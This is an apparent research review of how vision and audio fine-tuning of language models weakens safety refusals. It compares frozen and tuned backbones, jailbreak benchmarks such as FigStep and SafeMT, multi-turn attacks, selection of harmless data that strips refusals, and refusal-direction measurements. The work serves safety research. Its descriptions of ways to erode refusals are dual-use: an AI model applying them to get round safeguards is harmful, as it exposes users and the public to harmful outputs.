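Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a VLM with a fully frozen backbone. Such a model's harmful-response rate on text would stay at the original 10.4%, since the weights and input would be unchanged. Its rate on the image tests is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the 96.2% comes from the images and how much from the tuning. Lee and colleagues could have run a preliminary version of this test with the projector from the first training stage.

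Lee and colleagues also did not tune Llama-2-Chat on a text version of the same data, so the 44-point rise on text shows that the weight changes weakened refusals, but not that learning to use images was responsible. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The same backbone, carefully tuned on Dolly, answered 48.85% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 58.1% for Lee and colleagues' VLM. The two groups scored answers differently and may have used different prompts from the collection, so the 9-point gap is not an estimate of what images added. But a backbone tuned only on harmless text can evidently answer nearly as large a share of jailbreak prompts as one that has undergone visual tuning.

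## Vision models whose language backbone is fully frozen

Freezing nine of Llama-2-Chat's 32 layers prevented about a third of the safety loss on text. Freezing every layer necessarily prevents all of it, because the backbone's answers to text-only requests can't change if none of its weights do. The evidence on how the same backbone responds to a harmful request that comes with an image is more limited and more mixed.

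### What freezing guarantees

With a projector, the argument is short. A text-only request bypasses the encoder and projector, so the backbone processes the same tokens as before with the same weights:

H(frozen, text) = H(original, text)

Because the language backbone is frozen, the weight effect on text is zero, and the image has no tuned backbone weights to interact with. If adding an image to the same request produces more harmful answers, the increase is the image effect on the original weights. This effect includes anything the adapter learned during its own training.

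Cross-attention adapters need one more condition, because their layers sit inside the backbone. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind that many later systems copied, puts a gate on each added layer. In simplified form, the layer changes a text token's hidden state h to

h′ = h + g · A(h, V)

where V is the image features, A is the cross-attention layer and g is the gate. If g is zero, h′ equals h, and the frozen layers compute exactly what they computed before. As *NVLM* explains, the gates can be on for requests with images and off for text, so performance on text cannot fall.

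LLaMA-Adapter does not meet this condition. According to *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (2023), its developers froze all of LLaMA and trained 1.2 million parameters of added prompts, with a gate that starts at zero and opens during training. These prompts also act on text, since their first purpose was to teach LLaMA to follow instructions, so the model's answers to text change even though its original weights do not. Prefix tuning, a similar method, raised Llama-2-Chat's harmful-response rate to about 25% in experiments by Qi and colleagues. To know whether the guarantee holds, we therefore need to know whether any trained part stays active on text, as well as whether the backbone was frozen.

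A frozen backbone is guaranteed to behave like the original model only if the system prompt and chat template are the same and the conversation contains no images. An image uploaded earlier in the conversation still counts, because it remains in the context. Freezing also preserves the original model's faults, including any weaknesses in how it refuses requests.

Researchers can use a frozen VLM, but not a tuned one, to check the test itself. If the frozen VLM and the original language model both always choose the most probable next token, they should give identical answers to text. Any difference points to a mistake in the set-up, such as a changed template.

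Developers can also get the same guarantee without freezing anything by keeping the original chat model and sending it every text-only request. This requires hosting two models, which a single multimodal model is meant to avoid. Tuning the VLM with LoRA reduces the extra hosting, because the original weights are still there and the developer can switch off the LoRA weights for text-only requests.

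### How Meta trained the Llama 3 vision adapters

Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describe the best-documented large system of this kind. They inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of Llama 3 and trained the new layers together with the image encoder:

| Stage | Language model | Encoder and cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
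| Pre-training on about 6 billion image-text pairs, then about 500 million images | Base model, frozen | Trained |
| Supervised fine-tuning on conversations about images | Instruction-tuned model, frozen | Trained |
| Reward model that scores answers | Language reward model, frozen | Trained |
| Direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers | Presumably frozen | Trained |

The last row is slightly uncertain because the paper says only that Meta further trained the "vision adapters" at that stage. *NVLM* also describes the Llama 3 language model as frozen throughout multimodal training.

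Between the first two stages, Meta replaced the base language model with the instruction-tuned one and kept the adapter. The adapter therefore did most of its learning on a model that had not yet had safety training. It could hardly have learned to get around refusals at that stage, though it could have during fine-tuning. The swap also suggests that an adapter can work with a closely related version of its model after further training, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a finished VLM's adapter on the original backbone.

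Meta's largest model has 405 billion parameters, and its adapter's cross-attention layers add about 100 billion more, a quarter as many as the backbone has. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues added a projector of only 50 million parameters to a frozen model of 743 billion, or about 0.007% as many. Both backbones count as frozen, but when an image is present, Meta's added layers can alter the hidden states at every fourth layer, so the combined system could differ from the original chat model as much as a tuned one does.

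### What freezing costs in visual ability

If freezing were free, developers would have little reason to tune the backbone at all. Nvidia measured the cost by training its cross-attention model, NVLM-X, with the backbone either frozen or tuned during supervised fine-tuning. Scores are percentages, except for OCRBench, which has a maximum of 1,000:

| Test | 34B frozen | 34B tuned | 72B frozen | 72B tuned |
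|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 72.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 696 | 802 | 722 | 828 |

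Freezing the backbone lowered scores by almost nothing on photographs and by 5 to 8 points on diagrams, charts and documents. With two further tests included, the average loss on the percentage scores barely shrank with size, from 4.5 points at 34B to 4.1 at 72B. On diagrams, charts and documents, the loss grew slightly. However, the two sizes used backbones from different developers, so this is a weak test of scale.

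Nvidia also trained the tuned versions on a large text-only collection, much of it mathematics. A frozen backbone can't learn from such examples, so they may explain part of the gap on MathVista. The tuned 72B model scored 2.5 points higher than its original backbone on text tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Nvidia did not measure refusals in either version, and a gain in mathematics doesn't show whether refusals changed.

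Freezing the backbone probably hurts performance more when the projector is small. *NVLM* reports that freezing the backbone of a projector-based model during fine-tuning leads to poor results, and attributes this to the projector's limited capacity. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran both of the usual training stages on LLaVA-1.5's data, but trained only a single-matrix adapter and kept the backbone, Google's small chat model Gemma-2-2B-it, frozen. The resulting model answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about objects and their relations, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Freezing can't account for the whole gap, because Gemma is also much smaller than LLaVA's backbone.

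Larger backbones can do more with the same kind of projector. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter projectors for frozen Qwen3 models and two much larger ones, in a study from October 2026. These are the scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU:

| Frozen backbone | Parameters | MMMU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 45.3 |
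| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 43.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 billion | 56.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 743 billion | 56.8 |

Scores without the image stayed roughly flat within each model family, so the rise from 4 to 14 billion parameters reflects better use of images and not just better guessing. The two largest models had different training set-ups, so the change in score at the last step can't be attributed to size alone. With a later backbone, GLM-5.3, the same recipe reached 62.9%, 21 points more than without images.

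Some of the remaining weaknesses came from the training data. Training the GLM-5.2 projector further on just 1,000 examples raised its score on matching points between pictures from 26.2% to 56.4%. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues did not train a version with an unfrozen backbone, so their results show how capable a frozen model can be but not how much better a tuned one would do.

### InstructBLIP on harmful requests with images

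InstructBLIP is a 2023 VLM whose developers froze both the image encoder and the language model, Vicuna v1.1, and trained only a small transformer between them. Zong and colleagues included it when they tested ten VLMs on VLGuard. The test set has 558 harmless images, each with a harmful request, and 442 images that are harmful themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to harmless questions over GPT-4V's:

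| Model | Backbone | Harmless image, harmful request | Harmful image | Preferred to GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Frozen | 92.5 | 92.5 | 9.9 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Frozen | 96.4 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Tuned | 87.5 | 72.6 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Tuned | 80.7 | 55.9 | 21.5 |

A frozen backbone does not guarantee refusals when the prompt includes an image. InstructBLIP answered nearly every prompt, and more than LLaVA did at both model sizes. This does not show that tuning made LLaVA safer, because the two models also differ in Vicuna version, adapter and training data.

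The 92.5% figure also can't be attributed to the images, because nobody gave Vicuna v1.1 the same requests as text. Vicuna had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it might have answered many of them anyway. Some VLGuard requests are mild. One is a request for personal details about the people in a picture of a woman watching a musician, and many chat models would respond by describing what they see.

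The scoring also penalizes weak models, because the rate counts every answer, even a useless one. InstructBLIP answered harmless questions much worse than LLaVA did, so some of its answers to harmful questions may also have been short or irrelevant.

A model may also answer because it doesn't recognize the harm. The harmful images include hateful memes and deceptive advertisements, and a model that misses the point of a meme has no reason to refuse. This can't be the main explanation for the 7B model, which answered just as often when the harm was in the written request. Those requests still refer to the image, but the model didn't need to recognize harm in the image to refuse.

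### Llama 3.2 Vision in SafeMT

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in two sizes, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. Both models presumably follow the recipe in the Llama 3 paper, which describes an unreleased version of Meta's vision models. Their results look very different from InstructBLIP's.

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 17 VLMs 2,000 harmful requests with images and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The 11B model gave harmful answers to 15.9% of the requests and the 90B model to 10.7%, the lowest rate of the 17. The rate was 15.4% for GPT-4o and 41.4% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a tuned successor of LLaVA-1.5. On a sample, the judge agreed with human labels 89% of the time. In some categories, it used a criterion other than refusal. For example, it counted financial advice as unsafe unless the model added that it was not a professional.

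SafeMT and VLGuard use different requests and scoring, so InstructBLIP's 92% and Llama's 16% can't be compared directly. LLaVA-1.5-7B was tested on both, so it can serve as a rough common reference. On VLGuard, InstructBLIP-7B answered 5 to 20 percentage points more often than LLaVA. In a separate SafeMT comparison, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 58.0% of single requests and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 13.7%. One frozen model therefore did worse than LLaVA and the other did far better, so freezing the backbone doesn't by itself determine how a VLM behaves with images.

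Zhu and colleagues also ran something close to the missing comparison between text and images on original weights. They took MM-SafetyBench, another set of harmful requests with images, and replaced each image with a detailed description written by another VLM. Every model was safer with the descriptions except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. If Meta froze the backbone and the added layers are inactive on text, running the Llama 3.2 models on the descriptions amounts to testing the original Llama 3.1. With the original weights, using images instead of descriptions would then make the 11B model less safe and leave the 90B model as safe or safer.

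The 90B result comes from one model on one test. If it holds up, it is important because it suggests that images do not always weaken the refusals of an untuned backbone. A text description spells out a harm that the model would otherwise have to identify on its own, so the text version of a request should be easier to refuse and look safer. That makes the 90B result more surprising.

### Why the two models might differ

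The most obvious difference is the backbone. Llama 3 was trained on millions of human instructions and preference judgements, while Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies. Llama 3 therefore had more refusal behaviour to carry over to images, if text refusals carry over at all.

Refusals learned from text don't always carry over to prompts with images. In another experiment, Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples together with ordinary image questions. Its response rate on AdvBench fell from 6.5% to zero, but its response rate on harmful requests paired with harmless images fell only from 87.5% to 85.1%. A backbone can evidently refuse harmful text requests and still answer most of those that come with an image. LLaVA's backbone had already been tuned to answer questions about images, though, so one that never went through visual tuning might refuse more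 of these requests.

Meta may also have taught the adapter to refuse. It trained the vision adapters on preferences between answers to questions about images, and could have included harmful requests among those questions. Llama's low rates would then reflect new safety training rather than old refusals that survived. Testing the adapter right after the swap to the instruction-tuned model, before any fine-tuning on conversations, would distinguish these explanations, but only Meta has that version.

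InstructBLIP's adapter may have learned to make the frozen language model answer rather than refuse, because its developers trained it on public datasets of captions and image questions, where the right response is always an answer. In experiments by Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, projectors trained on direct answers suppressed the frozen models' reasoning, more strongly in the smaller models. With the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode switched on, the share of MMMU-Pro responses that contained any reasoning was 19% for the 4B model, 26% for the 8B, 81% for the 14B and 62% for the 32B. If this kind of training affects refusals in the same way, a small frozen VLM could stop refusing because of its adapter alone, while a large one might be mostly unaffected, but nobody has tested this with harmful requests.

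Lee, O'Neill and colleagues also liken behaviour taught through an adapter to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger prompt can override. A system prompt might undo an adapter's push towards answering, but a jailbreak prompt might also undo refusals that an adapter had learned. In SafeMT, the rates for Llama 3.2 Vision rose to 49.6% and 42.2% when seven exchanges led up to the harmful request. That fits a weak guarantee, but GPT-4o's rate rose to 50.8% in the same test, so long conversations may be hard for every model.

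Poor vision is an unlikely explanation for Llama's low rates. The unreleased versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 84.4% and 92.2% on DocVQA, so they could read most text in an image. Poor vision is a more serious concern for frozen models with small projectors, which may look safe because they fail to read a harmful instruction hidden in a picture. Freezing the language backbone of NVLM-X lowered its document scores by about 6 points. A reading gap of that size could hide a few points of harmful answers on a test such as FigStep, but not 44 points.

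### How image content reaches a frozen backbone

Even if the adapter has learned nothing that weakens refusals, images could fail to trigger them if image vectors don't resemble word vectors closely enough. The shift in LLaVA's hidden states pointed to such a mismatch, but LLaVA's backbone had already been tuned.

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layer at which the resemblance appears in a frozen backbone. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features that people can often interpret. Because Gemma's weights had not changed, autoencoders trained on the original text model still applied. The image vectors did not begin to match language-model features whose descriptions fitted the picture until around layer 18 of 26. By contrast, the safety layers that Li and colleagues identified in Llama-2-Chat end before the middle of the network. If the layers that determine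 refusal in Gemma are at a similar depth, the content of a harmful picture might become recognisable only after them.

Results from GLM-5.2 complicate this. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues traced how the hidden state at each layer would affect the final word probabilities, and could identify the patches showing a dog as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier could separate the object from its background using the projector's output alone. So the information is present early, but the image vectors start almost at right angles to the text vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 on average. This similarity climbs to almost 0.5 over the first dozen layers and exceeds 0.9 near the output.

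Both findings are compatible with a backbone that receives an image's content early, but in a form that doesn't yet trigger the refusals it learned from text. They also fit the shift in hidden states that Zou and colleagues found in MiniGPT-4, which also has a frozen backbone. However, these experiments used ordinary images. Testing this explanation would require repeating the measurements on harmful images and checking whether the requests the model refuses are those whose image vectors match text features earliest.

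### The missing matched experiment

A brief search found no study that trained frozen and unfrozen versions of one VLM on the same data and measured refusals in both. NVLM-X comes closest. If Nvidia kept the weights, it could run the safety tests without further training, although the text-only data used to train the unfrozen version would still confound the comparison.

A small version of this experiment would need only one new training run, because Venhoff and colleagues have published the code and weights for their frozen Gemma model, which was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 data. The new run could start from the same first-stage adapter and unfreeze Gemma for the second stage. Researchers would then give both models the same complete written requests, once alone and once with a blank image, and test how well each model understands ordinary pictures.

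If the frozen model also stopped refusing when given a blank image, the adapter could still be responsible, so it would help to test the first-stage adapter as well. The choice of backbone matters too, because a model that already answers many of the test requests as text has few refusals to lose, so both versions would look equally unsafe.

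## Audio models tuned on recordings or on their transcripts

Most vision studies also lack the text-tuned control, a second copy of the model tuned on the same harmless examples in text form. Roh and colleagues ran this control on audio models, which have the same three parts as a VLM, except that the encoder processes sound instead of images.

### The same questions as speech and as text

They compared the two kinds of tuning in two models, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which also accepts images and video. In both, they froze the audio encoder and tuned the backbone with LoRA. A recording therefore produced the same encoder output before and after tuning, and any change in the answer came from the backbone.

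The training examples came from SD-QA, a collection of short factual questions that native speakers from 11 accent regions read aloud. A typical one asks when the polio vaccine was developed, and the answer is "1955". Roh and colleagues took a quarter of the 6,083 recordings, favouring harmless questions that an automatic measure rated as relatively similar to harmful requests. They tuned one copy of each model on the recordings and another on the transcripts, with the same answers, LoRA settings and number of steps. Then they played every version the 520 AdvBench instructions in a synthetic voice. These are the harmful-response rates in percent:

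| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on transcripts | Tuned on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 2.12 | 20.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 16.35 | 9.42 |

Whether a model is tuned on recordings or on their transcripts can change how much safety it loses, and which does more harm depends on the model. After tuning on transcripts, Qwen2.5-Omni went from answering one prompt to answering 85, while Audio Flamingo 3 went from answering 40 to answering 11. The idea that fine-tuning of any kind weakens refusals does not explain the drop in Audio Flamingo 3, and audio in the training data does not explain why the transcripts did more harm to Qwen2.5-Omni than the recordings did.

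The result for Audio Flamingo 3 is more reliable than the one for Qwen2.5-Omni. Audio Flamingo 3's two tuned versions differ by 18 points, and its rate rose further, to 32.12%, when it was tuned on three quarters of the recordings. The gap for Qwen2.5-Omni is only 7 points, which could be due to the random seed. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and changing only the seed has moved harmful-response rates by up to 9 points in text fine-tuning.

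The choice of recordings also mattered more for Qwen2.5-Omni than the choice between sound and text. When Roh and colleagues picked a quarter of the same recordings by two other measures of similarity, audio tuning raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 23.46% and 30.09%, compared with 16.35% from transcripts. It is therefore doubtful that text is generally worse than audio for this model. It is safer to say that both forms can harm Qwen2.5-Omni, while only the recordings harmed Audio Flamingo 3, which rules out a single explanation for both models.

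Other harmless datasets produced smaller effects. Audio tuning on synthetic speech with factual questions, or on spoken multiple-choice questions, left Qwen2.5-Omni's rate between 1.15% and 1.54%. Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose as high as 25.38% with the factual questions but stayed slightly below its starting level with the multiple-choice ones. The text control covers only SD-QA, so the contrast between the two models is untested on other data.

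### Architecture or training settings

Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's projector, a small two-layer network, places audio vectors far from the word vectors on which the backbone learned to refuse. Tuning on recordings changes how the backbone behaves in that distant region, where its refusals were never firmly established, while tuning on transcripts acts in the region where safety training took place and so preserves the refusals. They argue that Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output of the Whisper speech encoder to the backbone unmodified, so its audio and text vectors overlap and either kind of tuning can disturb the same refusals.

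This doesn't match Alibaba's description of the model very well. According to *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from Whisper, trained an adapter for it, then trained the encoder itself, and later trained all the model's parameters together. Qwen2.5-Omni therefore has an adapter too, and its encoder is no longer the original Whisper. Its audio and text vectors may still overlap more than Audio Flamingo 3's do, but that would be due to the training as much as the design.

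The backbone is unlikely to explain the difference, since both models use Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that, like the other model's, started as Whisper.

The two models' tuning settings differ more. Roh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.0001 for Qwen2.5-Omni, five times as high. Within each model, the settings were the same for recordings and transcripts, so they can't directly explain the gap between recordings and transcripts. But they could explain why transcripts harmed one model and not the other. Qi and colleagues found that a learning rate only two and a half times as high roughly doubled the damage from harmless text. Transcripts might also weaken Audio Flamingo 3's refusals at the higher rate.

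The audio training data is also more varied than the text. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists 553 questions in SD-QA, which in 11 accents make exactly 6,083 recordings. Each question is therefore heard in 11 different voices, but its transcript is the same line repeated 11 times. The measure that selected the examples for this comparison used only the wording, so it would have given all 11 copies the same score. The selected quarter would then hold about 138 different questions, and the text-tuned model would train on each of them 33 times over three passes.

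A model soon memorizes 138 short answers, and its updates then shrink because little error is left to correct. Training on the transcripts may have changed Audio Flamingo 3's weights very little at its low learning rate, while Qwen2.5-Omni, trained at the higher rate, may have overfitted to them. This is a guess, but it would produce the pattern in the table without any difference in architecture. Measuring how far the weights moved in each run would help test this, as would repeating the comparison with one voice per question and the same learning rate for both models.

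Audio Flamingo 3 answered 29 fewer harmful prompts after tuning on transcripts, a drop too large to attribute to the sampling of prompts. Even if tuning changed the model very little, that would not explain the drop. The architectural account would explain why refusals survived tuning, but not why they became more frequent.

Separate evidence suggests that text tuning affects how Qwen2.5-Omni handles sound. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) tuned the model by reinforcement learning on written science questions, without audio. Its average score on a test of audio understanding rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, compared with 68.6% after tuning on audio questions. They found that much of the gain came from better reasoning about the text of the questions. These results make it plausible that a change in refusals learned from text would carry over to speech, although they don't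 show that the audio and text vectors overlap.

### The refusal direction

Roh and colleagues also looked inside the models for a trace of the lost refusals. For each layer of the backbone, they took the hidden state at the last token of every spoken AdvBench prompt, before any tuning. They averaged the states for the prompts the model refused and for those it answered, and subtracted one average from the other:

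r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, answered)

The resulting vector r is called the refusal direction. To measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing a given prompt, they projected its hidden state onto this direction:

p = h · r / ‖r‖

They kept r fixed and compared the average of p across all 520 prompts before and after tuning. In both original models, p rose sharply in the late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 26 when counting from 0 to 27. These are the approximate averages at layer 26:

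| Version | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 186 | 310 |
| Tuned on a quarter of the recordings | 34 | 37 |
| Tuned on a quarter of the transcripts | close to the original | 42 |

Tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings weakened both its refusals and the measured signal, while tuning it on transcripts preserved both. With three quarters of the recordings, the signal fell to about 8.

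For Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction is unreliable. The original model refused 519 prompts and answered one, so the second average in the formula is the hidden state of a single prompt. The supposed refusal direction therefore includes that prompt's peculiarities, such as its topic or length. Averaging 40 prompts, the number that Audio Flamingo 3 answered, reduces the random error to about a sixth of that from one prompt. The usual method needs no answered harmful prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, contrasts 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers but point out that the direction still separates models with different harmful-response rates.

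At this data size, though, it puts the two tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni in the wrong order. Roh and colleagues say the signal fell further after text tuning, in line with the higher harmful-response rate. But they report a signal of 42 after text tuning and 37 after audio tuning, so the version that answered more harmful prompts kept slightly more signal. Their description better fits tuning on half the transcripts, which nearly eliminated the signal.

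The signal is also a poor predictor of how often a model refuses. In Audio Flamingo 3, it fell by about 80% after tuning on a quarter of the recordings, but the model still refused about 80% of the prompts. This may be because late layers mostly prepare the next word, so a model just tuned to answer with dates and names will be further from starting with "I'm sorry", however it represents the request. Projecting harmless questions onto the same direction would show how much of the fall is unrelated to harm.

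Roh and colleagues conclude from these results that the tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. They argue this partly on the grounds that the frozen encoder preserves the information it had before. But the encoder can preserve the words of a request without determining whether the request is harmful. The backbone presumably does that, and its weights did change.

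Recognition of harm has to be measured separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computes a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction, and compares it with the refusal direction. Shifting a harmless request along either direction can make a model refuse, but the two had opposite effects in a test designed to tell them apart. If audio tuning preserved the harmfulness signal but greatly weakened the refusal signal, that would directly support the claim that tuned models still recognize harm but refuse less.

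Roh and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, in which they added a system prompt telling the tuned models to refuse harmful requests. One version of Audio Flamingo 3, tuned on half of the SD-QA recordings, answered 24.42% of AdvBench prompts without the system prompt and none with it. The model must still be able to identify harmful requests to follow that instruction, unless the prompt made it refuse harmless ones too.

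They say this split between recognition and refusal sets audio models apart from text models, where they think tuning damages both. Guo and colleagues' results are evidence against that contrast, since chat models tuned on harmless text also seemed to keep their ability to recognize harmful requests.

### Random recordings and the 87% result

A third model in the study, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio, answered 87.12% of the AdvBench prompts after tuning on a selected quarter of the SD-QA recordings, up from 4.62%. With randomly chosen recordings, the rates at three data sizes were 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69%, the first two within 2 points of the starting rate. The 87% rate therefore reflects an unlucky or deliberate choice of harmless data. A developer who tunes on an ordinary sample should expect much less damage, though the 32.69% result shows that some is still possible.

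Roh and colleagues had to leave Kimi-Audio out of the text control because its public tuning code requires audio, so it can't help separate the effect of audio from that of tuning. It was also tuned the most aggressively of the three models, with a learning rate ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3 and five passes through the data instead of three.

The result also depends heavily on AdvBench. On a second set of 939 harmful prompts, tuning raised the same model's rate only from 14.16% to 26.30%. Roh and colleagues call this set SafetyBench, but its size and number of prompts per category match *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a collection of risky questions. Many AdvBench prompts are commands with similar wording, so perhaps one change in the model's behaviour affected most of them at once.

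In an exploratory test, Roh and colleagues added background noise to the tuning recordings. Kimi-Audio's rate on AdvBench was 0.96% after tuning with café noise and 18.46% after tuning with traffic noise. The questions and answers were the same as in the clean recordings, so their content alone can't account for the 87%. Either the sound of the recordings matters a great deal or the outcome varies widely from run to run. Several runs with different seeds would show which.

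SD-QA answers are often a single date or name, so some of the compliant replies may be as short and useless as those Vishnubhotla and colleagues found after text tuning. Roh and colleagues tested the tuned models on a set of reasoning problems. Kimi-Audio lost 5.3 points and Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4, while Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7. But those problems also have short answers, so the test didn't measure whether the models could still write a detailed reply.

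### From speech to images

The main obstacle to applying these results to VLMs is that the audio models had already been trained on audio before the experiment. According to Goel and colleagues, Nvidia trained Audio Flamingo 3's adapter, then its encoder, and then the whole model, on data that included 8 million questions about audio. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 300 billion tokens of audio-related data and even more image and video data. The "before tuning" column in the first table therefore corresponds to a finished VLM, not to a text-only chat model before visual training. Those scores may already reflect some safety loss from the original audio training, and the experiment measures only the effect of a little more tuning.

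More audio training doesn't always reduce refusals, either. Nvidia made a chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 by tuning the whole model on another 75,000 conversations about sound and music. Goel and colleagues report that this version refused 98.26% of spoken AdvBench prompts, compared with about 92% for the model that Roh and colleagues started from. The comparison is rough because the recordings and scoring may differ.

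LLaMA-Omni, an earlier voice model, is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen, Yue and colleagues tested both models on AdvBench by counting refusal phrases. Llama refused 96.54% of the written prompts and LLaMA-Omni refused 98.46%, so the changed weights had almost no effect on refusals of written prompts. LLaMA-Omni refused only 11.35% of the same prompts when they were spoken, a drop that a text-only test would have missed. It may not have understood every harmful prompt, since it did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.73% of the prompts whether they were written or spoken.

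Roh and colleagues have the opposite gap, because they tested safety only through speech. Audio Flamingo 3 remained safe on spoken prompts after tuning on transcripts, but its refusals of written prompts may have weakened. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) found a large difference between text and image prompts in a small VLM tuned on racist answers to questions about faces. With the smallest LoRA additions, a judge gave the model's answers an average misalignment score of 1.19 out of 100 on text prompts and 39.12 on questions with images. The tuning data was harmful and the two sets of questions differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the images alone. Still, a matched experiment should test every tuned model on text prompts as well as on spoken or image prompts.

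The audio tuning is also smaller. A quarter of SD-QA gives about 570 updates of eight examples each, while LLaVA-1.5's visual tuning has about 5,200 updates of 128. The harmful prompts all came from one speech synthesiser, whereas the SD-QA recordings are of real people, so the rates might change with natural voices. A spoken prompt also delivers the whole request through the encoder. Most VLM users type their request and add a picture, so the harmful words remain as text, the form that the backbone learned to refuse. The closest visual equivalent of a spoken prompt is a picture of a written instruction, as in FigStep.

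One vision study compares tuning on images with tuning on text, but its two datasets are not matched. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned four VLMs on 4,200 neutral questions about menacing pictures, and separately on text-only safety data. The image-tuned versions gave fewer harmful answers than the text-tuned ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tuning lowered the average rate of harmful answers across three tests from 68.71% to 23.76%. Further training on images can therefore also make a VLM safer, even without examples of refusal.

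Yang and colleagues argue that text tuning had less effect because it changes only the language model and leaves the visual pathway unchanged. But their image tuning also froze the encoder and updated only the language model. The training data for the two versions differed in both content and form, and either difference could explain the gap.

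## Restoring refusals by changing the training data

LLaVA's safety loss might come less from the images in its tuning data than from the near absence of refusals. If adding refusals restores safety while the images and architecture stay the same, their near absence could explain much of the loss. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* and concluded that visual tuning obscures a model's safety training without destroying it.

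### Which parts of a safety dataset matter

They started with VLGuard, whose training set teaches refusals on about 2,000 images. Roughly half the images are harmful. The rest are harmless and come with two-turn conversations, in which the model answers a harmless question and then refuses a harmful one. Wang and colleagues mixed this set with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA-1.5 examples, tuned released VLMs on the mixture with LoRA, and then changed one property of the safety data at a time. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent:

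| Training data | MM-SafetyBench, answered | FigStep, answered | XSTest harmful, answered | XSTest harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 96.4 | 100 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
| VLGuard unchanged | 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| Two-turn conversations split | 0.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 21.2 |
| Harmless questions removed | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 23.2 |
| Unrelated, harmless images | 0.2 | 0 | 7.0 | 20.8 |
| One fixed refusal sentence | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 29.2 |
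| Arbitrary reasons for refusing | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| VLGuard without ordinary examples | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 48.0 |

The model started refusing even without harmful images, contrasting examples or sensible explanations in its training data. Three other VLMs behaved much the same way, except that a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 still answered 38.4% of FigStep requests after training with unrelated images. Removing the ordinary examples raised refusals to about two thirds of the data, and the 7B model then refused nearly half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

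### Refusals of harmless medical questions

The next experiment removed the harmful requests too. The researchers took 2,000 questions from LLaVA-Med, a set of conversations about biomedical images, and replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". With the same 5,000 ordinary examples, refusals made up 28.57% of the data. They did not train the model to stop after that sentence, so it could go on to give a reason. The percentages before and after tuning were:

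| Model | MM-SafetyBench, answered | FigStep, answered | XSTest harmful, answered | XSTest harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.4 → 5.6 | 100 → 0.2 | 24.5 → 18.0 | 8.0 → 9.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.8 → 1.8 | 99.8 → 0 | 15.5 → 9.5 | 10.0 → 9.6 |
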